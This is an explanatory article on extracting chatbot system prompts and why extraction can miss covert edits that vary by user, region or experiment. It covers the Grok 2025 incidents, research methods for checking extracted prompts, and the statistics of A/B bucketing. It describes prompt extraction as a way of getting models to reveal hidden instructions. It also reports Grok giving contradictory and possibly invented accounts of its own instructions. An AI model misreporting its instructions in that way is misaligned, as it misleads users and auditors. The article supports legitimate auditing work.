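# Why extracting a chatbot's system prompt can miss hidden edits: prompts that vary by user, region, experiment and topic

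## What is a system prompt, and what does a user see by extracting it?

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a language model's provider, or a developer building an application on the model, places before the user's messages. Users normally do not see it. A typical one gives the model a name, the current date, a list of tools and some rules about tone, length and sensitive subjects. These instructions can greatly change how a chatbot behaves. *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, a collection on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, describes "study mode", which OpenAI added to ChatGPT, its chatbot, in July 2025 to lead students towards an answer with questions and hints instead of doing their homework for them. OpenAI explained that custom system instructions, written with teachers and other specialists, power the feature.

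People try to read these instructions because they shape the answers but are hidden from users. Prompt extraction means getting a model to repeat or describe its hidden instructions by talking to it. This often works because the model receives the instructions and the user's messages as one continuous text, so a model that can quote the messages can usually quote the instructions too. Some people extract prompts out of curiosity, and others do it as a sort of audit. An audit is hardest when the edit is covert, meaning that someone changed the instructions to alter the model's behaviour without telling users, and possibly without telling their own colleagues. Whether extraction can expose such an edit depends largely on how the system prompt is produced.

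### How software assembles the text

The provider stores the system prompt as a template, more like a form letter than a single finished document. For each request, software fills in the blanks, keeps or drops sections according to various settings, adds the conversation so far and sends the result to the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published templates for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a repost on a Chinese developer site, reproduces them. The template for the Grok 3 chat assistant has a blank for the date. A line about searching the web appears unless a setting disables search. Several lines about earlier chats appear only where the memory feature is on, and within those lines the software writes "tapping" for a phone and "clicking" for anything else. There are slots for the user's own style preferences and custom instructions, and a line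 about replying in the user's language goes only to a version with the label "grok3mini". If the settings combine freely, search accounts for two possibilities, memory for four, and four further switches for two each. That makes 128 different texts from one template, before anyone fills in a date. None of this is sinister. xAI sanctioned the template and published it, and most of the switches have an obvious product purpose.

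One slot, named "dynamic_prompt", is harder to interpret because the software fills it with text that isn't in the template. That text may well be unremarkable, but a reader who has the whole template still can't tell what text was inserted for a given request.

Tools add further text partway through an exchange. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the conversation format for its gpt-oss models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The software first writes a message with the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date and the level of reasoning effort. A second message contains the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone and descriptions of the functions the model may call. The user's question comes last. The model then generates a call to the weather function. The software runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and sends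 everything again so that the model can write its answer. One question therefore produces two requests with different text. In later turns, the software should generally leave out the model's private reasoning from completed turns.

Software can also remove text from the model's input or add to it during a conversation. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software truncates it, and the user may not know which parts remain. In April 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a command that keeps it working until it meets a goal. Willison observed that this ordinary product feature seems to consist mainly of prompts that the software injects at the end of a turn.

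### Layers above the customer's own prompt

A chatbot's instructions often have several authors. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, then system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the developer, then messages from the user. A developer here is a customer who uses the model through OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. OpenAI says it has a system level because some rules should vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. It also warns that it may insert system messages into a developer's requests, and that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of these messages.

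OpenAI notes in its harmony guide that people usually use "system prompt" to mean the developer message, which ranks below OpenAI's own system message. A developer may therefore write what looks like the whole system prompt but is only part of it.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, describes two small API tests from within days of the model's release in August 2025. He first asked GPT-5 for the current date without giving it a system prompt, and it correctly answered 15 August 2025. He then added a system prompt telling it to speak French, and it gave the correct date in French. The model's training had ended months earlier, so something in the request must have supplied the date. Since the model still gave the correct date after he added his own prompt, that prompt had supplemented the hidden text rather than replaced it.

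In September 2025 independent testers at Andon Labs, who run models through simulated scenarios, complained in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that the GPT-5 API supplies today's date. Most customers would never notice that line, but it spoiled the test. The scenario was set on 10 August 2026, and the reasoning of the smaller model gpt-5-mini mentioned a conflict with its "system date" of 17 September 2025 and the possibility of a simulation.

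The rest of the hidden text is less certain. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a version with the date, a statement that the model is running behind an API, a default wordiness of 3 out of 10, and some technical settings. Willison could not confirm it but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked the model about its wordiness setting, the answer was also about 3 out of 10. One line about output channels matches the harmony guide word for word. This supports the extracted version but doesn't confirm it, since a model that OpenAI trained on that format might produce the line from training alone. The text looks like OpenAI's own default, and no one has suggested that an insider slipped it in. Willison complained that OpenAI had not documented it.

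### What an extraction can copy

An extracted system prompt is at best a copy of what one request received. The software chooses the template, sets the switches and fills the slots before the model generates a word. If another user's request included an extra paragraph, that paragraph isn't in the text given to this model, so questioning the model can't reveal it. Even if the model repeats its instructions in full and word for word, the user won't learn what other people received or what the same request will receive tomorrow.

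A model asked for its system prompt can shorten it, garble it, or produce a plausible prompt that never existed, though there are ways to test for this. Even a perfect transcript is evidence only of the prompt used for one request. To draw conclusions about the product, the user must also assume that everybody receives the same text, which extraction does not establish. The Grok template shows that even quite innocent prompts can differ between users.

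A system prompt is also only one of the things that shape an answer. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, and behaviour that comes from training need not appear as text in any request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other parts of the system that users deal with. It also repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Extracting such a message and confirming it would be good evidence of a breach, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that OpenAI has kept the commitment, because an extraction covers so little.

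### The Grok incidents of 2025

Outsiders have caught unwelcome edits this way, and the best-known cases concern Grok. In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users of Elon Musk's social network X got the chatbot to reveal its instructions, which told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* traces the screenshots to a user who goes by Wyatt Walls. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the line was among Grok's search instructions and appeared just after Grok had been naming Musk as the worst spreader of misinformation.

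Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the edit that this extraction revealed. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that he said xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. The Decoder adds that xAI's review process had reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. If that is right, users caught an edit that the company's own reviewers had missed. Babuschkin took the episode as proof that the system was working. That is partly fair, but the same prompt contained an instruction against displaying it, which he described as a precaution against the prompt appearing in answers by accident.

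xAI removed the line, but by April Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation on X had become evasive. The Decoder got the same evasions from two versions of the model and when it rephrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) infers that the company may have been using other controls, such as further training. This is an outsider's guess, but if it is correct, an accurate copy of the prompt would have shown nothing wrong.

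People noticed the second incident without extracting the prompt. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that people who asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match received remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* called the change in Grok's opinions "impossible to ignore". *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented the behaviour that day, and The Decoder reports that CNBC and Gizmodo each confirmed it. The behaviour lasted several hours.

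xAI called the modification unauthorized. Whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, and xAI restored the earlier version, promised stricter checks and began to publish its prompts. It described the edit only in general terms, as one that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* looked through the prompts that xAI published afterwards and found no sign of the influence, which is what one would expect if the company had already taken the line out.

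Grok's own account is weak evidence of the edit's wording. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok's replies attributed the behaviour to an order to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it into answers on unrelated subjects. The article rightly cautions that language models make things up. Engadget notes that when CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok denied it. One of these replies may have been invented, or they may have come from requests that carried different prompts, in which case both could be accurate. The replies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. xAI's statement confirms that there was an edit and roughly what it was for, but the sentences that circulated as its text remain unconfirmed.

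xAI's statement concerned the reply bot on X, which is one of several Grok products. SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, describes its public collection as holding prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the bot. The files that Volcengine reposted also include separate prompts for DeepSearch, a research feature, and for a button that explains posts. The bot's published prompt covers only a late step, in which the model writes a reply of up to 750 characters from an analysis that an earlier step produced. Someone who extracted the Grok app's full prompt on 14 May could have found nothing wrong in it, because the app and the bot have separate prompts.

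In a third episode, in July, Grok posted antisemitic material on X. xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, and Willison found that this line had never appeared in the prompts the company published. He thought the cause was a clumsy update by the company and did not suggest that a rogue employee was responsible. Once again, people noticed the posts before they learned about the prompt.

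The February and May edits were easy to catch mainly because they were conspicuous and apparently untargeted, rather than because extraction is a powerful method. No public account of either edit mentions a targeting rule, which is a condition that sends altered instructions with only some requests. In February, anyone who asked the chatbot for its search instructions could apparently find the offending line, which named Musk and Trump, so one curious user could expose it and others could repeat the result. In May, the bot was replying in public threads to strangers with no interest in South Africa, who could compare its answers. An edit that reached one account in a thousand, and made answers on a single subject only slightly more favourable to somebody, would have been harder to catch.

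## How do people check that an extracted prompt is genuine?

An extracted prompt needs checking because the model may have invented it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that models write prompts about as well as people do, so fluent wording and sensible content don't show that the text was in the request.

A model's description of itself also depends on how someone asks. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes JustAsk, an automated agent that questions other models about their instructions and favours the approaches that work. Microsoft's Phi-4 identified itself as OpenAI's GPT under one approach and correctly as Phi under four others. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer, depending on the approach. Of the 41 models that JustAsk questioned, 11 named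 the wrong developer. The developer's name is one of the first things people expect in a system prompt, and one of the few that an outsider can verify.

### Agreement as evidence

The usual remedy is a consistency check, which means asking repeatedly and treating the text as genuine if similar text keeps coming back. Zhang and colleagues set out a formal version. A service holds one secret prompt, p. It passes p to a language model, LM, together with the user's query, q, and returns what the model generates:

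f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

The investigator sends a series of queries and combines the answers into a single guess at the prompt, p. The paper assumes a limit of about 100 queries and a service that resets after each one. Invented text should change between attempts while a real prompt should stay the same, so agreement across many attempts makes invention a less likely explanation.

To find out how well this works, the researchers tested it with 11 language models on prompts they already knew. Their strict standard for success requires every sentence of the real prompt to appear word for word in the guess. A guess can fail that standard because of a single capital letter or stray space, so they added a looser one based on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A guess meets the looser standard if it reproduces at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order,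 with gaps allowed.

Anyone investigating a real product can't see its actual prompt, so one team trained a small model to judge extractions without it. The model learned from 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. The team took the extraction with the highest estimate as their guess. Among guesses with an estimate of 90% or more, precision (the share that were right) was above 90% for five of the chatbot models tested, on all three collections of test prompts. It was 80% for a sixth, the small model Alpaca-7B.

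These are good results, and the method cost less than a dollar per prompt even on GPT-4. But a guess counted as right if it met the looser standard. With GPT-3.5, 87.5% of guesses met the 90% criterion, and only 46.7% reproduced every sentence exactly. The difference is partly capitals and spacing and partly wording.

### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Many commercial models paraphrase their instructions instead of quoting them, so requiring word-for-word agreement is often too strict. JustAsk compares meaning instead. Zheng and colleagues ran it in January 2026 on 41 commercial models, which they reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one API. They revised the paper in June.

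JustAsk checks an extracted prompt by extracting it several times and comparing the results. Software converts each extracted text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. JustAsk measures how similar the results are when it repeats one approach and how similar they are when it switches to another, then averages the two to get a consistency score. It counts a score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction, and all 41 models met that threshold.

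A few extracted prompts could be checked against a more reliable reference. The prompt extracted from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI publishes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands file searches to a subagent called Explore, which has its own prompt. The software firm Piebald had recovered that prompt by decompiling Claude Code from its distributed code, and JustAsk's version had a similarity of 0.94 to Piebald's. For Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool with public source code, the similarity was 0.872. The researchers also report that in tests with known prompts, the consistency score and the similarity to the real prompt rose together over a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94.

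So agreement is some evidence of accuracy, but the threshold of 0.7 is less convincing as proof for all 41 models. The lowest score among them was 0.715, just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, 30 models would pass, and with 0.85, 19 would. Step3 passed with 0.770 despite naming three different developers. JustAsk's extraction from OpenAI's Codex CLI had a similarity of 0.671 to the real prompt, which was again available in the source code. The paper also doesn't explain why its full results give both halves of the score for every model when the caption says the team recorded one half for only two models and the other for 32.

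The content of the extractions is a bigger worry. By the researchers' classification, only Grok supplied actual prompt text. For 68% of the models, JustAsk obtained no more than a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. Two such descriptions will resemble each other wherever they come from. The paper's worked example gives a similarity of 0.891 to two differently worded statements that describe an assistant as helpful, truthful and unwilling to assist with crime. A model could produce both from its training, with no hidden prompt in the request.

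In some cases there may have been no hidden prompt to find. Whoever calls a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt. Willison's test of GPT-5 shows that a provider can add its own text, but some providers may not. In JustAsk's log for Claude Opus 4.5, the first attempt has the note "denied verbatim document". That denial may have been accurate, yet the extraction counts as a success with a score of 0.874. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that, without a public prompt for comparison, the score measures agreement between attempts rather than accuracy.

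### Whether everybody has the same prompt

Even a perfect score would leave a difficulty that begins with the formula. In f_p(q) = LM(p, q), the prompt p is fixed. Every query goes to the same p, and the investigator's only task is to recover it. This suits a laboratory test, where the researchers put the prompt there themselves. The software in the previous section works differently, because it assembles a text for each request. A better description of such a service would be

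f(q, c) = LM(p(c), q)

where c stands for the circumstances of the request: the account, the region, the date, the app or API through which it came, the settings and the conversation so far. Someone who asks 100 times from one account on one afternoon has kept most of c constant. Agreement among those 100 answers is good evidence that the text is stable under those conditions, but it says nothing about the text that other accounts receive.

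The access route also matters. JustAsk accessed models through an API aggregator, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation. An accurate copy of what the API adds to a request doesn't show what the company's consumer app adds. Similarly, a copy of the Grok app's prompt would not have shown the edit to the bot on X.

Pooling extractions from different accounts also causes problems. Suppose that 99 users extract the same text and one user's copy has an additional sentence. Under the formula there is only one prompt, p, so the additional sentence must be an error, most likely something the model made up. Zhang and colleagues' method returns a single best guess, so anyone applying it to the pooled copies would get one text where two existed. If an insider had added the sentence for one account in a hundred, the odd copy would be the only evidence of the edit, and a careful investigator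 could discard it as noise.

These explanations are hard to separate in real extractions. For a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on 13 March 2024 and compared it with a public copy dated 4 March. They extracted it in Spanish, French and Portuguese, and all three versions lacked the same three sentences and included the same new one. The missing sentences told Claude to help people express widely held views that it disagrees with, to avoid stereotyping, and to treat controversial topics carefully. The new sentence concerned web links and videos, which Claude could not open. Because the three versions agreed so closely, the researchers thought it plausible that the extraction was correct and that Anthropic had updated the prompt in the meantime.

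That is the most natural reading, and nobody has suggested that the change was unauthorized. But the same evidence would also fit two prompt variants in use at once, one of them without the guidance on contested subjects. Telling these apart would have required extractions from several accounts on the same day.

The paper's four extractions from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, are less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues describe them as consistent, and all four do describe a large Google model, still in development, that can write, translate and answer questions. But the German version ends by asking for feedback and the Dutch one offers to support answers with sources, and neither line is in the other three. The model may have added these lines itself, or the requests may have carried different prompt text. Calling the four broadly consistent doesn't address which happened.

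Volunteers who collect leaked prompts rely on similar checks. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products from six public collections and asked the maintainers how they verify a submission. The maintainers reported repeating an extraction in independent chat sessions to rule out text the chatbot made up, and checking whether the prompt is coherent and plausible for the product. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the account, region and experiment group stay the same unless the person also changes them.

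The auditors then compared the collections and, for 50 of the 88 prompts, found a copy of the same product's prompt in another collection. Of those 50, 22 had an overlap above 70% and 8 were nearly identical. Lin and colleagues treat high overlap as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompt, but they do not treat low overlap as evidence that someone did. They attribute low overlap to differences in how much people recorded, different dates and, in a few cases, comparing different model generations. For example, GPT-5 had an overlap of only 26.1%, which they attribute to a different extraction date and different tools.

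These explanations are sensible and probably right in most cases. But they don't include variants for different users, so any such variant in the data would have been classified under one of the other headings. Even the close matches may not be independent confirmation, because two separately maintained collections could have copied a text from the same original post.

### How much can go missing from a good match

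A covert edit can be a single sentence telling a model to favour a company or play down a subject. The checks above measure how much of a text matches, so they are least sensitive to edits this short, and they become less sensitive as the prompt gets longer.

Zheng and colleagues, for example, give the length of Claude Code's system prompt as 6,973 tokens. Their detailed results show that this is the combined length of the main agent's prompt, which has 1,707 tokens, and the prompts of four other agents. The table applies the 90% criterion to both figures and to the Explore subagent's short prompt, on the assumption that each length includes a harmful 30-token sentence that someone has added.

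| Text | Length in tokens | Missing tokens that a 90% match tolerates | Share of the text in a 30-token sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five Claude Code prompts | 6,973 | 697 | 0.4% |
| Main agent only | 1,707 | 170 | 1.8% |
| Explore subagent | 439 | 43 | 6.8% |

An extraction of the full 6,973 tokens could leave out the harmful sentence and 22 others of the same length and still count as a success. An extraction of the main agent's prompt alone could leave out five such sentences, and even an extraction of the Explore prompt could leave out one.

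The 90% criterion made more sense for the prompts on which Zhang and colleagues tested it. In one of their three collections, they excluded prompts longer than 256 tokens. At that length, an extraction can miss at most 25 tokens and still pass, so one that missed a 30-token sentence would fail. The same omission would pass in a prompt of 300 tokens or more, and commercial prompts are often far longer than that.

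A change of far fewer than 30 tokens can matter. One of Zhang and colleagues' test prompts told the model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess left out "or equal to", which reverses the label for 0.5, but it still scored 90.9% and passed. Additions can also pass, because the score measures only how much of the real prompt the guess covers. Another guess added an instruction to write a program and scored 90.7%.

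The overlap measure that Lin and colleagues used does penalise additions, but it has the same weakness with long texts. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. Their copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy has about 237,000 because it includes full descriptions of the tools. That difference is innocent, but even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be only about 60%. If someone added a suspicious sentence of 150 characters to the shorter prompt, the overlap between the original and the edited copy would be 99.9%, and the two would count as near-identical.

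JustAsk's comparison of meanings is no better suited to finding hidden edits. It is designed to ignore differences in wording, and Zheng and colleagues present the Explore result, which had a similarity of 0.94, as a success because the two texts impose the same rules in different words. This is reasonable for a security researcher who wants to know whether the gist of a prompt has leaked, but an auditor looking for one altered instruction needs details that a summary score doesn't show.

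### Comparing line by line

People checking an extracted prompt don't have to rely on a summary score. They can compare two texts with any ordinary comparison program, which marks each added or deleted line, however long the rest is. A 30-token sentence that makes up 0.4% of a prompt would appear as one highlighted line.

People already compare successive versions of a prompt line by line. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the instructions that were visible while versions 1.x and 2.0 of the program were running. The prompt went from 188 lines to 169, with 26 lines removed and 7 added. The old prompt contains 162 of the new prompt's 169 lines, or 96%, so it would count as a copy under a criterion of 90% matching lines. The line-by-line comparison shows which seven lines are new. These changes were an ordinary revision that came with a product release.

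Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude chat app. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code arrange them as a dated history in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to files, so that he could see what changed from one model to the next.

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) takes this furthest by recording the text inside each release of Claude Code, with token counts and a log of changes across 216 versions. Piebald takes the text from the program itself, so a model can't have invented it. The collection also shows why the version matters. In June 2026 the Explore prompt had 575 tokens, while the text JustAsk extracted in January had 439. Anthropic may have lengthened the prompt in between, JustAsk may have missed some of it, or the two may count tokens differently. Comparing JustAsk's text with the January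 release could rule out some of these explanations.

Decompiling also has limits. According to Piebald, Claude Code has no single system prompt but more than 500 pieces of text, large portions of which the program includes only in certain environments or configurations. The collection therefore shows what the program could send, while an extraction shows roughly what it did send on one occasion. *how claude code builds a system prompt* (2026) says of extraction, "We can extract a final prompt, but we can't see how it was built." Decompiling would also miss any text that a provider's servers add after a request leaves the user's machine. For a chatbot on a website, outsiders usually have no program containing the prompt to decompile.

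Extractions from several people can be the best available evidence, and they are much more useful if each person records the account, region, date and client version (the version of the app or program). Ideally, each person also notes the model, the settings and whether the conversation was new. Investigators can then test possible causes of differences that would otherwise look like noise. For example, if two copies differ and were extracted on different dates, investigators can repeat the extraction from both accounts on the same day to see whether the difference persists. If it does, they can match the regions and client versions next.

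Extracting the prompt several times from each account helps to distinguish real variants from lines the model invented. Suppose two people each extract a prompt five times, and a line appears in all five copies from one account and in none from the other. If both accounts received the same text and the line appeared only by chance, any arrangement of five appearances among the ten copies would be equally likely. Only two of the 252 possible arrangements put all five in one account, so the probability is about 0.8%. People who compare hundreds of lines will occasionally see such coincidences, so they should repeat the test on new extractions before drawing conclusions. An invention that comes from the model's training should appear for both accounts if both use the same model and ask in the same way.

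This recovers only part of what the summary scores lose. A line-by-line comparison needs the prompt's actual wording, which JustAsk obtained from only one of its 41 models. With paraphrases, a difference in wording means little, and a sentence may be missing only because the model left it out. The comparison also misses an edit that none of the participants received. If an altered prompt goes to one account in a thousand, 20 volunteers with perfect copies will most likely find no difference, because all 20 will probably have the ordinary version.

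## What are the chances of extracting a prompt that only an experiment group receives?

Companies that run large apps and websites often compare versions of a feature through A/B experiments, in which software randomly divides users into groups, gives each group a different version and compares the results. A gradual rollout uses the same software to give a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. For a chatbot, the versions can be different system prompts. The chance of extracting a particular prompt depends on how the software chooses the group that receives it, how large the group is and how long the experiment runs.

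### How software assigns users to groups

Experiment software usually keeps a user in the same group from one message to the next. GrowthBook, a company that makes such software, explains the usual method in its documentation. The software combines an identifier, such as the user's account number, with a seed that belongs to the experiment, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns the same input into the same random-looking number every time. Here the number is a decimal between 0 and 1. In an experiment with two equal groups, users with a number below 0.5 get one version and the rest get the other.

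An experiment can also leave most users out. In GrowthBook's example of a 50/50 experiment on 20% of traffic, users with values from 0 to 0.1 get the first version, users with values from 0.5 to 0.6 get the second, and everyone else is outside the experiment. If the company raises the coverage to 40%, the ranges become 0 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.7. A user at 0.05 keeps the same version, a user at 0.15 joins the experiment, and a user at 0.3 stays out. Changing the split between the versions, however, moves some people from one group to the other. GrowthBook advises against altering a running experiment.

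Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* describes nearly the same procedure. Statsig's software usually sorts users into 10,000 numbered buckets, so each bucket holds about 0.01% of them. It doesn't store a list of assignments, because recalculating a user's bucket gives the same answer. If a company releases a feature to half its users, withdraws it and later releases it to half of them under the same rule, the same people get it both times.

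Each experiment normally has its own random text, called a salt, which serves the same purpose as GrowthBook's seed. Amplitude's *Experiment Evaluation* explains that without a salt, anyone who received the new version in one experiment would receive it in every experiment. With separate salts, a person who misses the variant in one experiment has a separate chance of receiving it in the next.

An account holder's group depends on the account number, so starting a new chat doesn't change it. Changing devices may not change it either, since Optimizely's *How bucketing works* says that a user sees the same variation on every device. GrowthBook recommends identifying logged-out visitors by a random code that the browser stores, so on a chatbot that works without an account, switching browsers might put the same person in a different group.

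### The sampling formula

Let f be the share of accounts that receive a variant. An account chosen at random is outside the group with probability 1 − f. If n accounts are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are outside is (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one is in the group is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a variant goes to 1% of accounts and 20 people extract their prompts, the probability that all 20 miss it is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires 299 accounts, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. For small groups, dividing 3 by the fraction of accounts that receive the variant gives approximately the number of accounts needed for a 95% chance.

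| Share of accounts in the group | Chance with 20 accounts | Accounts for a 50% chance | Accounts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 35 | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The n in the formula is the number of accounts, not the number of attempts. If someone extracts the prompt a hundred times from one account, the chance of finding a variant given to 1% of accounts is still 1%, because either all hundred requests carry the variant or none do.

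Repeating the extraction would help if the software randomly assigned each request to a group. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes something closer to that, though it involved faulty infrastructure rather than prompts. In August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. If each request had been routed independently, 100 requests from one account would have had a 55% chance of encountering the error at least once. In practice the routing was "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so 100 requests within one conversation would have had a lower chance. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted.

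The formula can also show how strong a negative result is. If 20 volunteers compared their prompts line by line and a variant reached 14% of accounts, there would be only about a 5% chance that all 20 missed it. Finding no difference is therefore decent evidence against a variant that large, but a variant reaching 5% or 1% of accounts could still exist. A hundred matching prompts would provide the same level of evidence against a variant reaching about 3% of accounts.

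These figures assume that each account is assigned to a group independently, but this isn't always true. Statsig lets its customers assign groups by organisation instead of by person, so that everyone at a company gets the same version. Optimizely's *Assign variations with bucketing ids* describes a similar option, which gives users with the same identifier the same variation. If the 20 volunteers work for four companies and the experiment assigns whole companies, n is 4 and the chance of finding a 1% variant falls from 18% to 4%.

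The figures also assume that extraction never fails. If the model leaves out the altered sentence half the time, a single attempt per account finds a 1% variant as rarely as perfect extraction would find a 0.5% variant, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 598 accounts. Repeating the extraction does help here. Five attempts would catch the sentence at least once in 97% of affected accounts if the omissions were independent, so 308 accounts would be enough. But that makes 1,540 extractions in all, and it would take fewer to extract once from each of 598 accounts and repeat the attempt only where a copy looks odd.

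Outsiders rarely know f, and a company's statement about it may be hard to verify. In April 2026, Anthropic's website stopped listing Claude Code as a feature of its cheaper Pro subscription. The Decoder quotes Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, as calling this a "small test on ~2% of new prosumer signups" that did not affect existing subscribers. This was a test of pricing, but if a prompt test selected accounts the same way, a 95% chance of finding it would require checking 149 new sign-ups. Checking existing subscribers would reveal nothing, so the formula applies only to accounts that the experiment could have selected.

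Willison doubted the 2% figure because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new price table. If the website had shown it to a random 2% of visitors, the chance of even three people all seeing it would be 8 in a million. The website may have shown the table to everybody while the restriction applied to 2% of new customers. Willison himself guessed that the table would be up for only a limited time, but neither he nor his readers could check.

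### Short experiments and repeated checks

An investigator also has to extract the prompt while the experiment is running. GrowthBook's rule of thumb is that each version needs at least 100 to 200 conversions (purchases or whatever else the company is measuring). A shop with 50 orders a week would need four to eight weeks to compare two versions. A chatbot with millions of users could collect that much data far sooner, although a company may run the experiment longer to measure small effects.

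Suppose an experiment runs for 14 days within a 90-day period, and investigators extract prompts from 299 accounts on one randomly chosen day of that period. The chance that the experiment is running that day is about 16%, so their chance of finding a variant that 1% of accounts receive falls from 95% to 15%. Checking the same accounts every two weeks would restore the 95%, because one check would be sure to fall within the experiment. Checking them daily wouldn't improve the odds further, since each account stays in its group, but it would show when the variant appeared and disappeared.

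A small panel of volunteers is much more likely to find some variant than a particular one. GrowthBook encourages companies to run many experiments in parallel. If a provider ran ten prompt experiments over a year, each on a separately chosen 1% of accounts, 20 volunteers who kept checking would have an 87% chance that at least one of them was selected for an experiment. But most of what they found would probably be ordinary product testing. Their chance of receiving a particular covert edit sent to 1% of accounts would still be 18%, even if its author chose those accounts at random.

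Gradual rollouts are easier to find because an account that misses the new prompt at 1% coverage will receive it at 100%. Anyone who extracts the prompt regularly should therefore see the change eventually, but they may never see an edit that stays in a small group until someone removes it.

### The plan-mode test in Claude Code

In March 2026, a Claude Code user discovered that he was in a prompt experiment. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model writes out what it intends to do and waits for the user's approval before changing any code. The user, a developer called ramoz (2026), complained in *Please do not A/B test my workflow* on 14 March that his plans had become worse. When he asked the model why, it replied that its instructions were to limit plans to 40 lines, include no sections on context, and delete prose before deleting file paths.

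He then appears to have decompiled the program and found the experiment in its code. He later removed this technical evidence from his post. Readers discussing it on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, understood that he did so because of Anthropic's terms of service.

An article titled *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* preserves an outline of what he found. The experiment ran on GrowthBook and had four versions, labelled "null", "trim", "cut" and "cap". The "cap" version had the 40-line limit. When a user left plan mode, the program recorded the plan's length, whether the user approved it and which version they had. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's source, posted as *source dump of claude code*, has the same four labels and identifies "null" as the control, which leaves the instructions unchanged. Neither source would be enough alone, but the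 engineer who ran the experiment confirmed the main points.

The engineer replied in the Hacker News discussion that newer models could plan well with less direction, so shorter plans might give users similar results while hitting their usage limits less often. The experiment had several variants, and the user who complained and a few thousand others had received the strictest one. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, so the engineer had ended the experiment.

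This was a sanctioned product experiment, not an insider's covert edit, though the people in it had not been told. The article about silent testing accuses Anthropic of testing how much context it could remove before users objected. The source copy fits the engineer's explanation better. It gives the average cost of a session as the main measure, and lists negative feedback, tool errors and extra requests as signs that the plans had become too thin. It also records that users had rejected 20% of the shortest plans and 50% of the longest. These rates don't show that shorter plans are better, because long plans may go with difficult tasks.

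No one has published the share of users in the strictest group. If f had been 0.3% (3,000 users in a million), for example, outsiders extracting prompts from random accounts would have needed 998 accounts for a 95% chance of finding the group's prompt. The discovery took only one account because its owner was already in the group and had noticed something wrong. Asking the model about its instructions then worked well. The model could have invented the 40-line limit, but the engineer's reply confirmed it.

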